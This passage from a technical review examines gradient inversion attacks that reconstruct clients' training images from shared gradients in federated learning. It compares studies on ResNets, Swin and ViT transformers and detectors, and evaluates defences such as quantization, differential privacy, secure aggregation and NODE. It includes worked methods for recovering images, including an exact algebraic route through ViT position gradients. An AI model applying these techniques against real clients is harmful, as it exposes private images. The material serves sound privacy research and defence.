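The 2026 revision more cautiously presents the link between layer order and leakage as a pattern in the results, not as cause and effect. Changing from post-activation to pre-activation moves the ReLUs as well as the normalization. It removes the ReLU after each addition, and that ReLU obstructs the error signal. The pre-activation network might leak more for that reason alone.

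A controlled test would move the normalization layers while leaving every ReLU in place, train both networks to the same accuracy and attack them with the same images. It should also attack both networks in inference mode, where the extra terms disappear. If those terms explain the difference between the networks, most of the difference should disappear too. If it remained, the ReLUs would be the likelier cause. In August 2025, Valadi and colleagues did half of this comparison by attacking the post-activation network in both training and inference mode. They did not run the inference-mode attack on the pre-activation network but assumed that it would succeed.

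Two other results suggest that normalization alone does not determine whether a network leaks images. In the August 2025 version, an object detector rebuilt with pre-activation blocks still leaked nothing in training mode. Swin-T, an image transformer that normalizes each image separately, without batch statistics, was the most vulnerable model tested for the 2026 revision, although the August 2025 version had suggested that this kind of normalization might make networks safer.

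## Current image classifiers and object detectors

Swin-T's leak raises the question of whether resistance to gradient inversion has anything to do with residual networks in particular. Swin-T is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of features and passes these lists through a series of blocks. In each block, an operation called attention first combines information from different patches, and a small fully connected network then processes each patch separately. Both steps add their input to their output, so transformers have skip connections throughout, as ResNets do. Transformers normally use layer normalization, which rescales each patch's features by their own mean and variance, so it works the same way in training and inference.

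### Five classifiers at full resolution

For the 2026 revision, Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern classifiers using one 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, with the label known. They also attacked versions of the same networks adapted to small CIFAR images. The table shows where they judged the attack to have recovered meaningful content.

| Network | How it combines information across the image | 224 by 224, standard design | 32 by 32, adapted design |
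|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | attention within small windows | partly | yes |
| SwinV2-T | attention within small windows | no | yes |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutions | no | no |
| MaxViT-T | convolutions and attention | no | no |
| ViT-B/16 | attention across the whole image | no | no |

All five networks have skip connections, but only Swin-T leaked at full resolution. Resistance is therefore not limited to ResNets, and the presence of skip connections doesn't predict it. The revision's abstract draws the stronger conclusion that modern, performance-optimized models consistently resist meaningful reconstruction, which doesn't account for the partial success on Swin-T.

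Comparing Swin-T with the closely related SwinV2-T gives a clue about what affects leakage. Swin-T normalizes before each attention and MLP layer, whereas SwinV2-T normalizes after. The two versions of ResNet-18 differ in a similar way, and the pre-activation version leaked in training mode while the post-activation version did not. But layer order can't be the whole explanation, because SwinV2-T also computes attention differently, and ViT-B/16 resisted even though it normalizes first.

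The comparison uses a single photograph, chosen in a way that favors finding leakage in Swin-T. The researchers drew five candidates at random, attacked each on Swin-T and kept the one they recovered best. They then attacked that photograph 30 times on every network, tuning the attack for each network. They consider selecting the photograph on Swin-T conservative, because Swin-T had leaked most in preliminary tests. However, a photograph that is easy to recover from Swin-T may not be the easiest to recover from ViT-B/16, so the test may exaggerate the gap between them.

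An unlucky start probably does not explain the failures, because the attacks were run repeatedly. On Swin-T, recognizable structure appeared within the first few iterations and was stable across runs, while 30 attempts on the other networks produced nothing comparable. The attacks used no learned image prior, so the results do not cover attackers who have one.

### First layers and small images

Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T both start by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and computing 96 features from each. Three later steps each halve the resolution, so a 224 by 224 image becomes a 7 by 7 grid. A 32 by 32 image would shrink to a single position, so people who use these networks on CIFAR usually change the first layers to preserve more detail, typically by making the patches smaller. Both Swin models leaked recognizable images after such an adaptation.

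Small images are easier targets, probably because they have fewer unknowns for the same number of equations. A color patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values. For each of these 48 positions, the first layer's gradient provides 96 equations, one per feature, and the unknowns are the values at that position in every patch. A 32 by 32 image has 64 patches, so an attacker who knew the error signals could use the 96 equations to solve for the 64 unknowns at each position and recover the whole image. A 224 by 224 image has 3,136 patches but still only 96 equations per position, so the attacker depends on later layers for the rest of the information.

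The count applies to the standard 4-by-4 patches, and it can't explain why ConvNeXt-T resisted the attack at 32 by 32 in the adapted design. Changing the first layers also changes the resolution of every later layer, so the CIFAR results show only that the Swin models become easier to attack when image size and architecture change together.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, the most extensive comparison of the two families. They matched ResNets with Swin transformers of similar size and attacked them on CIFAR-10. Every attack used cosine distance, Adam, a small total variation penalty and 3,000 iterations. The table includes the other networks they tested.

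| Network | Family | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 11.30 | 0.095 |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 11.58 | 0.078 |
| RegNetX-4.0GF | convolutional | 13.82 | 0.320 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | convolutional | 14.70 | 0.270 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 31.88 | 0.967 |
| MViTV2-T | transformer | 23.65 | 0.864 |
| DaViT-T | transformer | 25.92 | 0.935 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 36.24 | 0.989 |
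| Swin-S | transformer | 37.85 | 0.988 |

The images recovered from the Swin models closely resembled the originals, while those from the ResNets showed little or nothing. The researchers had trained the networks to more than 99 percent accuracy on their training data, so training evidently doesn't protect every architecture as much as it protected the networks in earlier studies. In the paper's example pictures from ImageNet, the Swin reconstructions were again much better than the ResNet ones.

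Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers are generally more vulnerable than convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-T does not fit this pattern neatly. It has no attention but borrows many other design choices from transformers, and it leaked more than two of the four transformers in the table did.

Both studies found Swin-T highly vulnerable, but their results differ for ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B on 32 by 32 images. Zhang and colleagues recovered images from ConvNeXt-T at 32 decibels and from ViT-B at 44, whereas Valadi and colleagues recovered nothing meaningful from either. One likely reason is the first layers, which Valadi and colleagues adapted to small images. Zhang and colleagues specify the original 4-by-4 patches for ConvNeXt-T, which leave only one position in the last stage. The final average pooling, which hides much of the information in an ordinary ResNet, then has nothing to average.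 Their ViT-B also appears, from its number of weights, to have kept its 16-by-16 patches, which divide each CIFAR image into only four.

Valadi and colleagues object that many reported successes involve models used on kinds of data they weren't designed for. That objection applies to these tests, but it doesn't explain the failure on ResNet-50, which also kept its original first layers and shrank each image to a single position.

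The ResNets may also have looked safer than they were because Zhang and colleagues used the same attack settings for every network, while Valadi and colleagues tuned theirs. Geiping and colleagues, using up to 24,000 iterations, averaged about 21 decibels on ten CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-50, compared with 11 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the 10-decibel gap makes it risky to attribute the lower figure to ResNet-50 itself.

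### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T

Zhang and colleagues turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T in stages and attacked the network at each stage to find out which design choices matter. Each row below includes all the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 10.58 | 0.090 |
| More channels | 10.74 | 0.083 |
| Different number of blocks at each resolution | 10.56 | 0.073 |
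| First convolution replaced with separate 4-by-4 patches | 12.97 | 0.173 |
| Separate spatial filter for each channel | 11.86 | 0.133 |
| Wider middle of each block | 12.06 | 0.143 |
| Larger filters, 7 by 7 | 13.40 | 0.235 |
| First activation and max-pooling removed | 15.43 | 0.492 |
| ReLU replaced with GELU, a smooth alternative | 12.42 | 0.175 |
| One activation per block | 29.93 | 0.956 |
| One batch normalization per block | 30.57 | 0.961 |
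| Layer normalization, with biases in all convolutions | 36.86 | 0.993 |
| Separate downsampling layers | 33.79 | 0.986 |
| Final changes to reach ConvNeXt-T | 31.88 | 0.967 |

Removing activations had by far the largest effect, raising the PSNR by 17.5 decibels while the network kept its skip connections, batch normalization and roughly the same depth. The many ReLUs in a ResNet may therefore be a bigger obstacle to the attack than any of the features usually cited as the cause. The network's accuracy barely changed (from 84.4 to 84.8 percent), so a difference in how well it had learned is unlikely to explain the result.

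In a separate test of the activations in each block, removing the one after the skip connection's addition helped the attack considerably. Pre-activation blocks also lack that activation, which supports the suspicion that the placement of their ReLUs, and not only of their normalization, makes them leak more. Zhang and colleagues argue that the activation reduces the information available to the attacker, but their experiment would have given the same result if the activation only made the search harder.

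The other effects are less certain. Zhang and colleagues list the patches in the first layer among three important changes, but the patches cut the mean squared error by only 41 percent, and their criterion was a cut of more than half. Layer normalization meets the criterion, but it was added together with biases in every convolution, and Du and colleagues had found that biases alone help an attacker. The effect of any stage may also depend on the changes before it.

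With GELU, the PSNR fell by 3 decibels, which is surprising because a smooth activation should suit an attack that relies on second derivatives. The paper's explanation is that smoother networks are more robust and so reveal less. But the drop is about as large as the variation between images (2.6 to 3 decibels), and in the separate test the reduction was only marginal.

### Attention, and an exact route into vision transformers

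Zhang and colleagues also blame attention, arguing that it processes the whole image at once and therefore memorizes more. Their evidence comes from attacks that matched only the gradients of certain layers. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

| Gradients used | ViT-B | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 43.70 | 36.24 |
| First layers | 67.43 | 34.38 |
| Attention | 39.61 | 17.72 |
| Fully connected layers in the blocks | 36.98 | 17.06 |
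| Normalization | 36.57 | 16.65 |
| Output layers | 19.01 | 11.71 |

Attention layers leaked a little more than the fully connected layers beside them, but on Swin-T the difference was only 0.7 decibels, less than the variation between images. Gradients from ViT-B's normalization layers, which have only about 50,000 weights, were enough for an excellent reconstruction. ConvNeXt-T also leaked, although it has no attention layers, so attention is a weak explanation for the leakage. Zhang and colleagues' slides for the paper's 2024 conference presentation list patches, layer normalization and fewer activations as the primary causes, but not attention.

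ViT-B's first layers stand out because their gradients gave a far better image than all the gradients together. Algebra accounts for this. A vision transformer of this type adds a trainable vector to each patch's features to mark the patch's position. Because the vector is simply added, its gradient for patch p is the error signal δₚ at that patch. The gradient of the weights that turn patches into features is

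Σₚ δₚxₚᵀ,

where xₚ holds the pixels of patch p. The attacker knows this sum and every δₚ, which leaves a set of linear equations for the pixels.

For example, take two patches of one pixel each and two features. The position gradients are (0.2, 0.1) for the first patch and (0.1, 0.3) for the second, and the weight gradients are 0.16 and 0.18. The attacker solves 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 0.16 and 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂ = 0.18, which gives pixel values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4.

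The standard ViT-B/16 has 768 features and divides a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 patches, so there are 768 equations for every 196 unknowns. One image's gradient determines the image exactly if the client shares the position gradients and the 196 error signals are linearly independent. The server does not need to alter the model. With several images, the position gradients are summed over the batch, so the server can no longer read each image's error signals from them.

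Valadi and colleagues favor ambiguity as the explanation for ViT-B/16's resistance in their tests, but the algebra suggests that the gradient of a single image is not ambiguous and that the search fails to find the image. In practice, nearly dependent error signals would magnify rounding errors, so a solution may be far from perfect. *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports that APRIL, an algebraic attack that exploits position gradients, reached a PSNR of 19.27 decibels on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a smaller transformer, ViT-S. That is well short of exact recovery, but it shows that a model that resists gradient matching may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

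Swin-T normally has no position vector for each patch, so this method cannot be used on it, although Swin-T is the more vulnerable network when the attacker has to search for the image.

### Object detectors

An object detector must locate and name every object in a picture. Its training label lists each object's class and corner coordinates, so an attacker who knows the label knows roughly what the scene contains and where. Even with the labels, Valadi and colleagues had great difficulty attacking YOLOv8-nano, a small, widely used detector.

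In the August 2025 version of their study, they first made the task easier by replacing photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with synthetic images and turning the detector into a classifier. The reconstructions still looked like noise. They then replaced about half of the network's main modules with the simple two-convolution blocks of ResNet-18, and the reconstructions began to show the right colors. After they replaced all the modules and put the network in inference mode, parts of the original photograph became recognizable, particularly around the detected objects. Attacks on the unmodified detector produced only uniform gray, even in inference mode. The SSIM was 0.025 for the successful attack and 0.016 for the gray image.

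They concluded that YOLOv8-nano was inherently robust because it was deep and lacked features that make inversion easier, such as skip connections. The experiment could not separate these causes, because replacing the modules both made the network shallower and changed its skip connections. The standard YOLOv8 also has some skip connections in the part of the network that extracts features.

#### The correction

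The 2026 revision attributes failures of this kind in inference mode to single-precision arithmetic. In double precision, the attack recovered faint structure from the photograph, so the unmodified detector's apparent robustness was at least partly due to rounding error. This effectively corrects the August 2025 result, although the revision does not present it as a correction.

Single precision keeps about seven significant digits and double precision about sixteen. Just below 1, neighboring single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. When a cosine similarity is close to 1, single precision cannot register a change of 10⁻¹⁰ in the gradient distance, because the change is about 600 times smaller than this spacing. The derivatives that guide the search can have similar errors. Without a usable signal from the gradient, the search would follow only the total variation penalty, which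 is lowest for a flat image, and this would explain the uniform gray.

The revision tested YOLOv8-nano with random weights, which may have made the problem worse. Untrained batch normalization has no effect in inference mode, so it can't restore a signal that fades from layer to layer. The replacement blocks may therefore have helped in the earlier success because a shallower network with more direct paths kept the signal above the rounding error, not because its gradient contained more information about the photograph.

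The detector is still hard to attack in double precision, where the reconstruction shows faint structure but not a recognizable photograph. A real client usually computes in single precision or lower, so the gradient it sends may contain rounding errors that the attacker can't undo. The revision still classifies the unmodified YOLOv8-nano as resistant in its normal training setup.

The episode shows that the usual safeguards for negative results can miss a numerical fault. Repeated runs with new starting noise and tuned settings share the same arithmetic, so they can all fail for the same numerical reason, although Valadi and colleagues argue that such runs rule out a faulty attack. A better check is to measure how much the gradient distance changes between noise and the real image, compare that change with the rounding error, and repeat the attack in double precision if the two are close.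 Rounding error seems less likely to explain the failures on full-size classifiers, because steps towards the real image consistently lowered the distance in the probe.

#### RetinaNet and DETR

The revision extends the detector tests to RetinaNet, which usually combines a ResNet with convolutional layers that predict objects at several scales, and DETR, which usually passes a ResNet's features to a transformer. Valadi and colleagues conclude that standard models at the scale of COCO consistently resist meaningful reconstruction, even under assumptions that favor the attacker.

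## Batch size, resolution, local training and altered gradients

In most of their tests on modern classifiers and detectors, Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker a gradient computed from one image in one training step. Real clients usually train on more images, often take several steps before sending an update, and sometimes alter it first. These conditions either give the attacker more unknown values to find or add errors to the gradient.

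### Several images in one gradient

A client with a batch of B images sends the average of their gradients. The attacker has to find B images whose gradients have that average, without knowing what each image contributed. Different batches can have the same average even if no two images have the same gradient. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the function x², whose derivative, 2x, is different at every point. The derivatives at 3 and −1 add up to 4, but so do those at 0 and 2. A network provides an equation for every weight, which rules out many such coincidences, but the attacker still has to find B times as many values as for a single image.

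Du and colleagues found the limit of about 30 images for ResNet-18 by testing batches of 1 to 100 on an untrained network. They also counted how many individual CIFAR-10 images an attack recovered, treating an image as recovered if its PSNR was above 18 decibels and its LPIPS was below 0.1. The table shows the results for a search over pixels.

| Batch size | Average LPIPS | Share of images recovered | Chance of recovering the most exposed image |
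|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.065 | 35% | 99% |
| 15 | 0.079 | 15% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.093 | 4% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.117 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.123 | 0% | 0% |

At a batch size of 20, the attack recovered few images, but nearly half the time it recovered at least the most exposed one. For a client worried about a single sensitive photograph, the last column matters more than the average.

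Attacks on full-size photographs can be much more sensitive to batch size. Valadi and colleagues added a second photograph to the batch in their attack on Swin-T, the one classifier that had leaked at full resolution. The reconstruction was then almost entirely noise, and SSIM fell from 0.387 to 0.108. They attribute this to the ambiguity that a second image introduces. But two photographs have about 300,000 values and Swin-T has roughly 28 million weights, so a shortage of equations is not an obvious explanation. The gradient may still have contained the information needed to reconstruct the photographs, even though the search failed to recover them.

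Larger batches also make the labels harder to infer. On ImageNet, Fan and colleagues inferred every label correctly in batches of 32, 97 percent in batches of 64 and 92 percent in batches of 128. Without label inference, their reconstructions were 1 to 2 decibels worse.

### Resolution and detail

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixel values, but a ResNet's gradient stays the same size because the network's convolutions reuse the same weights at every position. ResNet-18 has about 3,800 gradient entries for each value of a 32 by 32 color image, but only 15 for each value of a 512 by 512 one. A single 224 by 224 photograph has as many pixel values to recover as a batch of 49 CIFAR images.

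Du and colleagues also reported a resolution limit of about 64 by 64 pixels, based on attacks on single images at resolutions from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512. However, they used CIFAR-10 for the two lowest resolutions and ImageNet from 128 by 128 upwards. CIFAR-10 images are originally 32 by 32, so enlarging them adds pixels but no detail. The apparent limit coincides with the switch to more detailed photographs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of resolution from that of detail.

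Detail seems to matter even when resolution is fixed. Fan and colleagues sorted microscope images of lung and colon tissue, all 224 by 224 pixels, by total variation. Their attack averaged 19.6 decibels on the smoothest fifth and 16.1 on the most detailed fifth. Fine detail is also often the private part of an image. In Du and colleagues' ImageNet examples, reconstructions of clocks kept the outline but not the time shown, and reconstructions of pictures with text or numbers showed only the background.

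### Several local steps

A FedAvg update divided by the learning rate is the sum of several gradients, and the client computes the later ones at intermediate weights that the attacker never sees.

The one-pixel model used earlier, with the loss ½(wx − 1)² and w = 1, shows how local training can distort the recovered image. If the client's pixel is 0.8, the first gradient is −0.16. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight moves to 1.08, where the gradient is −0.109. An attacker who treats the average of the two gradients, −0.134, as a gradient at w = 1 recovers a pixel of 0.84. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight hardly moves, and the attacker recovers 0.801. An attacker who knows the learning rate and the number of steps can avoid the error by simulating both steps for every guess.

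Du and colleagues derive a formula in which the error grows with the sum of the later gradients. The formula assumes that the attacker treats the sum over all steps as a single gradient. If the weights barely moved and every step gave the same gradient, the attacker could remove the error by dividing that sum by the number of steps, so the formula can overstate how much the extra steps hinder an attack.

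They also measured the effect on an untrained ResNet-18. The client trained repeatedly on one batch of four CIFAR-10 images or eight CIFAR-100 images. The table gives LPIPS (lower is better for the attacker) for a search over pixels and a search over an image generator's outputs.

| Local updates | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-100, pixels | CIFAR-100, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
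| 1 | 0.0189 | 0.0750 | 0.0049 | 0.0288 |
| 2 | 0.1231 | 0.0952 | 0.0404 | 0.0630 |
| 4 | 0.1499 | 0.1554 | 0.1165 | 0.1205 |
| 6 | 0.1921 | 0.1607 | 0.1653 | 0.1514 |
| 8 | 0.2522 | 0.1984 | 0.2268 | 0.1852 |

In a more realistic test, the client made one pass over up to ten mini-batches of different images. The pixel search's LPIPS rose above 0.1 at three mini-batches on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100. With ten CIFAR-10 mini-batches, LPIPS was 0.143 if the attacker knew the mini-batch size and could imitate the client's steps, and 0.145 otherwise.

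Since that knowledge made little difference, the unseen weights were probably not the main obstacle in this test. Ten mini-batches of four contain 40 images, and a single gradient from 50 images already scored 0.117. The repeated-batch test differs because the number of images stays at four. A network can fit four images within a few steps, so its later gradients may differ greatly from the first.

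### When is an image unrecognizable?

Du and colleagues treat an LPIPS above 0.1 as a failed attack, but they don't apply the rule consistently. They describe the data as still recoverable after two local updates, even though the pixel search scored 0.1231 on CIFAR-10. Individual images can also be at risk when the average is above 0.1. With batches of 100, their generator-based attack averaged 0.132, but the most exposed image had a 9 percent chance of recovery.

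LPIPS scores also mean different things for different images. Fan and colleagues asked three volunteers to compare reconstructed tissue images with the originals. The average LPIPS was 0.345, far above the 0.1 threshold, but the volunteers found a strong match in 20.4 percent of cases. By contrast, *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes CIFAR-10 reconstructions that scored 0.320 as noisy and unrecognizable. The threshold may be reasonable for small photographs, but researchers can't apply it to other images without checking what people can see in the reconstructions.

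### An attack on realistic batches

Fan and colleagues make the strongest case that ordinary federated training leaks images. They argue that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. On a small fully connected network, earlier searches ended with images whose gradients were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the observed one. Adding noise of 16 brightness levels out of 255 to every pixel of the real image moved its gradient by less than 0.1. The earlier searches had therefore failed to find any image that fitted the gradient well, whether the real one or a different one.

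This is good evidence about single images in that network. Their proof that only one image can fit the gradient requires a fully connected first layer. They extend it to convolutional networks by analogy, although a convolution can leave the attacker with too few equations to determine the image. The proof also does not cover batches, where different inputs can give the same average, as their own x² example shows.

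Their attack, FedLeak, changes the search in two ways. At every iteration it matches only the largest half of the gradient entries for the current guess. It also blends the slope at the guess with the slope at a nearby point, which steers the search away from steep regions. It uses no learned image prior and no batch statistics. On batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, matching half the entries gave 21.3 decibels, compared with 15.1 for matching all. The evidence for the blending is weaker, because the table that tests different blending strengths repeats five scores from the table that tests different shares of matched entries, probably by mistake.

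Most tests used ResNet-10, a shallower relative of ResNet-18, with weights pretrained on ImageNet. On batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, FedLeak reached a PSNR of 23.1 decibels and the Geiping attack reached 10.3. On batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, FedLeak reached 19.0. Depth did not protect the images either, as PSNR for batches of 32 tissue images rose from 17.7 decibels on ResNet-10 to 18.2 on ResNet-18 and 18.9 on ResNet-34. Randomly initialized weights leaked more than pretrained ones, but further training made little difference after the first few rounds.

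More local training steps weakened the attack considerably. With mini-batches of 16 tissue images, PSNR fell from 18.4 decibels after one step to 15.6 after four and 13.6 after twelve, when the update covered 192 images. A flat gray rectangle could also score about 13.6 decibels, so the volunteers' judgments from the twelve-step setting are better evidence of a leak. Tissue images of the same type can look alike, and Fan and colleagues paired each original with its most similar reconstruction, so some matches may reflect the type of tissue rather than the particular image. But an older generator-based attack scored only 0.35 percent in the same test, so resemblance alone is unlikely to explain most of the matches.

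### Where the studies disagree

| | Fan and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Valadi and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | mainly ResNet-10; also ResNet-18, ResNet-34, two wider versions of ResNet-10 and three other types | ResNet-18 for the batch, resolution and local-step tests | two versions of ResNet-18, five modern classifiers, three detectors |
| Batch normalization | mode not stated | mode not stated | training and inference mode compared |
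| Batch size | 16 to 64 | 1 to 100 | 16 for ResNet-18, otherwise 1 or 2 |
| Local steps | 1 to 12 | 1 to 10 | 1 |

In all of these studies, more images and more steps make recovery harder. Their results differ on how much a better search could still recover, and normalization mode may explain part of the difference. Valadi and colleagues recovered nothing meaningful from 16 CIFAR-10 images on a standard ResNet-18 in training mode. FedLeak succeeded with the same number of images in Fan and colleagues' experiments, which does not contradict that result if their clients used inference mode. If the clients used training mode, FedLeak's success is strong evidence that the earlier attack failed because of its search. Running FedLeak on the same ResNet-18 in both modes would settle the question.

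The learning rate matters too. Clients in the FedLeak experiments used a rate of 0.0001, while Du and colleagues used 0.01 in their 100-round training experiment. At the lower rate, twelve steps may move the weights so little that the update resembles one gradient from 192 images. Fan and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the number of images. Their results may therefore not hold for clients who take larger steps.

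Finally, the two sides judge attacks by very different standards, so the same reconstruction could count as a leak in one study and a failure in the other. Fan and colleagues consider an image safe only when the reconstruction's PSNR falls below 10 decibels, but even a flat gray image would score higher than that against a typical photograph. Du and colleagues' LPIPS threshold can classify a partly recognizable image as safe.

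### Dropout

Dropout zeroes a random set of activations at each step, so even the right image gives the wrong gradient unless the attacker also guesses which activations the client zeroed. For a single image, the attacker can often work this out from the gradient, because a zeroed activation contributes nothing to the next fully connected layer and the gradients of all the weights leading out of it are therefore zero. In a batch, dropout may zero an activation for one image and leave it active for another, which makes it harder to tell from the gradient which activations were zeroed for each image.

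Valadi and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Daniel Scheliga and colleagues that infers the dropped activations and works reliably on batches of fewer than four images. They therefore do not consider dropout a dependable defense for very small batches. It may still make attacks on larger batches harder.

### Compression, clipping and noise

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which also removes information. Sparsification, or pruning, keeps only the entries with the largest magnitudes, so it might turn the gradient (0.31, −0.28, 0.05, −0.02) into (0.31, −0.28, 0, 0). Quantization rounds each entry to one of a few levels, and in the extreme case sends only the signs. Clipping usually shrinks a gradient that exceeds a maximum length. This hides the original length but keeps the direction, and a search by cosine distance uses only the direction.

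Du and colleagues tested these measures in a simulation with 100 clients. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, rounding the gradient to two bits per entry stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by no more than 5 percent. Clipping hardly affected the attacks, even when it noticeably damaged the model. They conclude that most such measures protect clients without a significant loss of accuracy, but they count losses of up to 30 percent as acceptable.

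Fan and colleagues found that defenses reduced accuracy much more on the tissue images. With one local step, only quantization brought FedLeak's PSNR below 10 decibels, and the model's accuracy fell to 10 percent. With twelve steps, the defenses could reach 10 decibels at an accuracy of around 50 percent. These losses might have been smaller with a less strict target than 10 decibels. Moving from one step to twelve without any other defense lowered PSNR by about 5 decibels and accuracy only from 90 to 85 percent, so extra local training gives some protection for a comparatively small loss of accuracy.

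The same study casts doubt on sparsification as a defense. Sparsification sends the largest gradient entries, and FedLeak worked about as well with the largest 20 percent of entries as with all of them. It worked very badly with the smallest 20 percent.

Differential privacy combines clipping and noise to provide a formal guarantee. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

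P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With small ε and δ, an observer can learn little from the output about whether a particular record was present. Clipping limits how much a record can change the gradient, and the noise hides a change of that size.

A strong differential privacy guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy. Guo, Huang and colleagues found that a standard method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.0 to 29.1 percent with ε = 4 and 20 clients. Much weaker settings may still stop existing attacks. Fan and colleagues combined differential privacy with Soteria, a defense that masks selected gradient entries, and found complete protection at ε = 100. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at that setting, since e¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁴³, so the defense may not stop future attacks. Fan and colleagues also cite a review of 89 federated learning applications in healthcare, only six of which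 used differential privacy.

### Secure aggregation

In a simple version of secure aggregation, two clients agree on a secret random number, say 100. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If their updates are 3 and 5, the server receives 103 and −95 and learns only that the updates add up to 8. The model trains on the same total as it would without the secret number, so this step doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

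The attacker sees the sum of the clients' updates as if it were an update from one client holding all their images. FedLeak became much less effective with two clients and failed with three, whose combined update covered 576 images. In every round, the protocol added about 702 seconds of computation for each client and 794 for the server, compared with 2.6 seconds for a client's local training. Fan and colleagues warn that a malicious server may be able to remove other clients' contributions from the sum by sending altered weights.

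### Two defenses from 2026

Noise of a fixed size does increasing harm as training progresses, because the true gradient shrinks and the noise does not. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* proposes a method called NODE that ties the noise to the gradient. The client sends

g′ = g + ‖g‖ · tan θ · n,

where n is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to the true gradient g. The cosine similarity between g′ and g is then always cos θ. At a similarity of 0.2, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient, but none of it points against the direction of descent.

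The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make the network easier to attack. Clients used batches of 16 and took one local training step. The CI-Net attack uses a neural network to produce the guessed images.

| Defense | Accuracy (percent) | SSIM, Geiping attack | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 0.470 | 0.987 |
| Pruning 90 percent of entries | 89.7 | 0.037 | 0.851 |
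| Differentially private training, noise 0.001 | 87.1 | 0.421 | 0.944 |
| Differentially private training, noise 0.004 | 85.1 | 0.046 | 0.293 |
| NODE, similarity 0.2 | 90.3 | 0.031 | 0.242 |
| NODE, similarity 0.1 | 89.3 | 0.030 | 0.079 |

Pruning appears to stop the Geiping attack, but CI-Net still recovers the images. NODE resists both attacks but slightly reduces accuracy. However, the tests use existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about NODE could design a new one. In a gradient with 11 million entries, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0003, so a similarity of 0.2 is still a strong trace of the true gradient. The paper's proof that NODE matches the privacy of differentially private training assumes that no image's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. Two images with opposite gradients break this assumption, because their average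 is zero.

Guo, Huang and colleagues propose HyperFL++, a defense that hides the image model from the server. Each client has a second network, called a hypernetwork, that generates the weights of the image model's feature layers from a private list of numbers. The client shares only the hypernetwork's weights and keeps the private numbers and the final classifying layer. The server's operator therefore can't run a guessed image through the client's model and compare gradients in the usual way.

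With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, HyperFL++ reached 71.8 percent accuracy, compared with 70.0 percent for ordinary FedAvg. The experiment deliberately made the clients' data uneven, so the gain may come from letting each client keep a classifier suited to its own data. The Geiping attack's PSNR on single images fell from 16.2 to 8.3 decibels. These tests used small convolutional networks and did not include deep ResNets. The operator could also search for the hidden numbers and weights along with the image, but Guo, Huang and colleagues argue, without proving it, that this search would be too large to succeed.

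## What a learned image prior adds

Pruning a gradient can stop the Geiping attack but still leave the images exposed to CI-Net, which uses a neural network to generate its guesses. The more an attacker knows about what images look like, the less information they need from the gradient. Total variation captures little more than the tendency of neighboring pixels to be similar. A network trained on a large collection of photographs captures much more, and several attacks use one as an image prior.

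### Searching among a generator's outputs

An image generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. Many attacks take theirs from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The attacker minimizes

D(∇L(G(z), y), g) + λ · R(G(z))

over z instead of over the pixels. The loop is otherwise the same as in a pixel search. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while a latent code may have only a hundred or so.

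Having fewer unknowns helps most when many changes to the pixels barely alter the gradient, as can happen in deep networks. In the earlier two-pixel example, where g₁ = x₁ + x₂ and g₂ = 0.01 · (x₁ − x₂), a search over pixels found the total brightness at once but needed thousands of steps to correct the contrast. Now suppose the attacker has a generator, G(z) = (0.6z, 0.4z), trained on images whose second pixel was always two-thirds as bright as the first. Then g₁ = z, so the total brightness alone gives z = 1 and the correct image, (0.6, 0.4).

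If the client's image is (0.4, 0.6) instead, the attacker still finds a z very close to 1 and gets (0.6, 0.4). The gradient of this wrong image differs from the observed one by only 0.004, which a little noise would hide. The generator supplied the contrast in both cases, so the attacker can't tell from the picture whether it is right.

Du and colleagues found that generator-based attacks did better than pixel searches on larger images and batches. They attribute this to the smaller search space and to what the generator has learned about images. On their scale of attackers' assumptions, where lower is more realistic, they rate knowledge of the client's data distribution at 2 and knowledge of batch statistics at 4. Clients don't have to disclose their data distribution, but a server operator who knows that they hold photographs of faces can train a generator on a public collection of faces.

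### A search inside the generator

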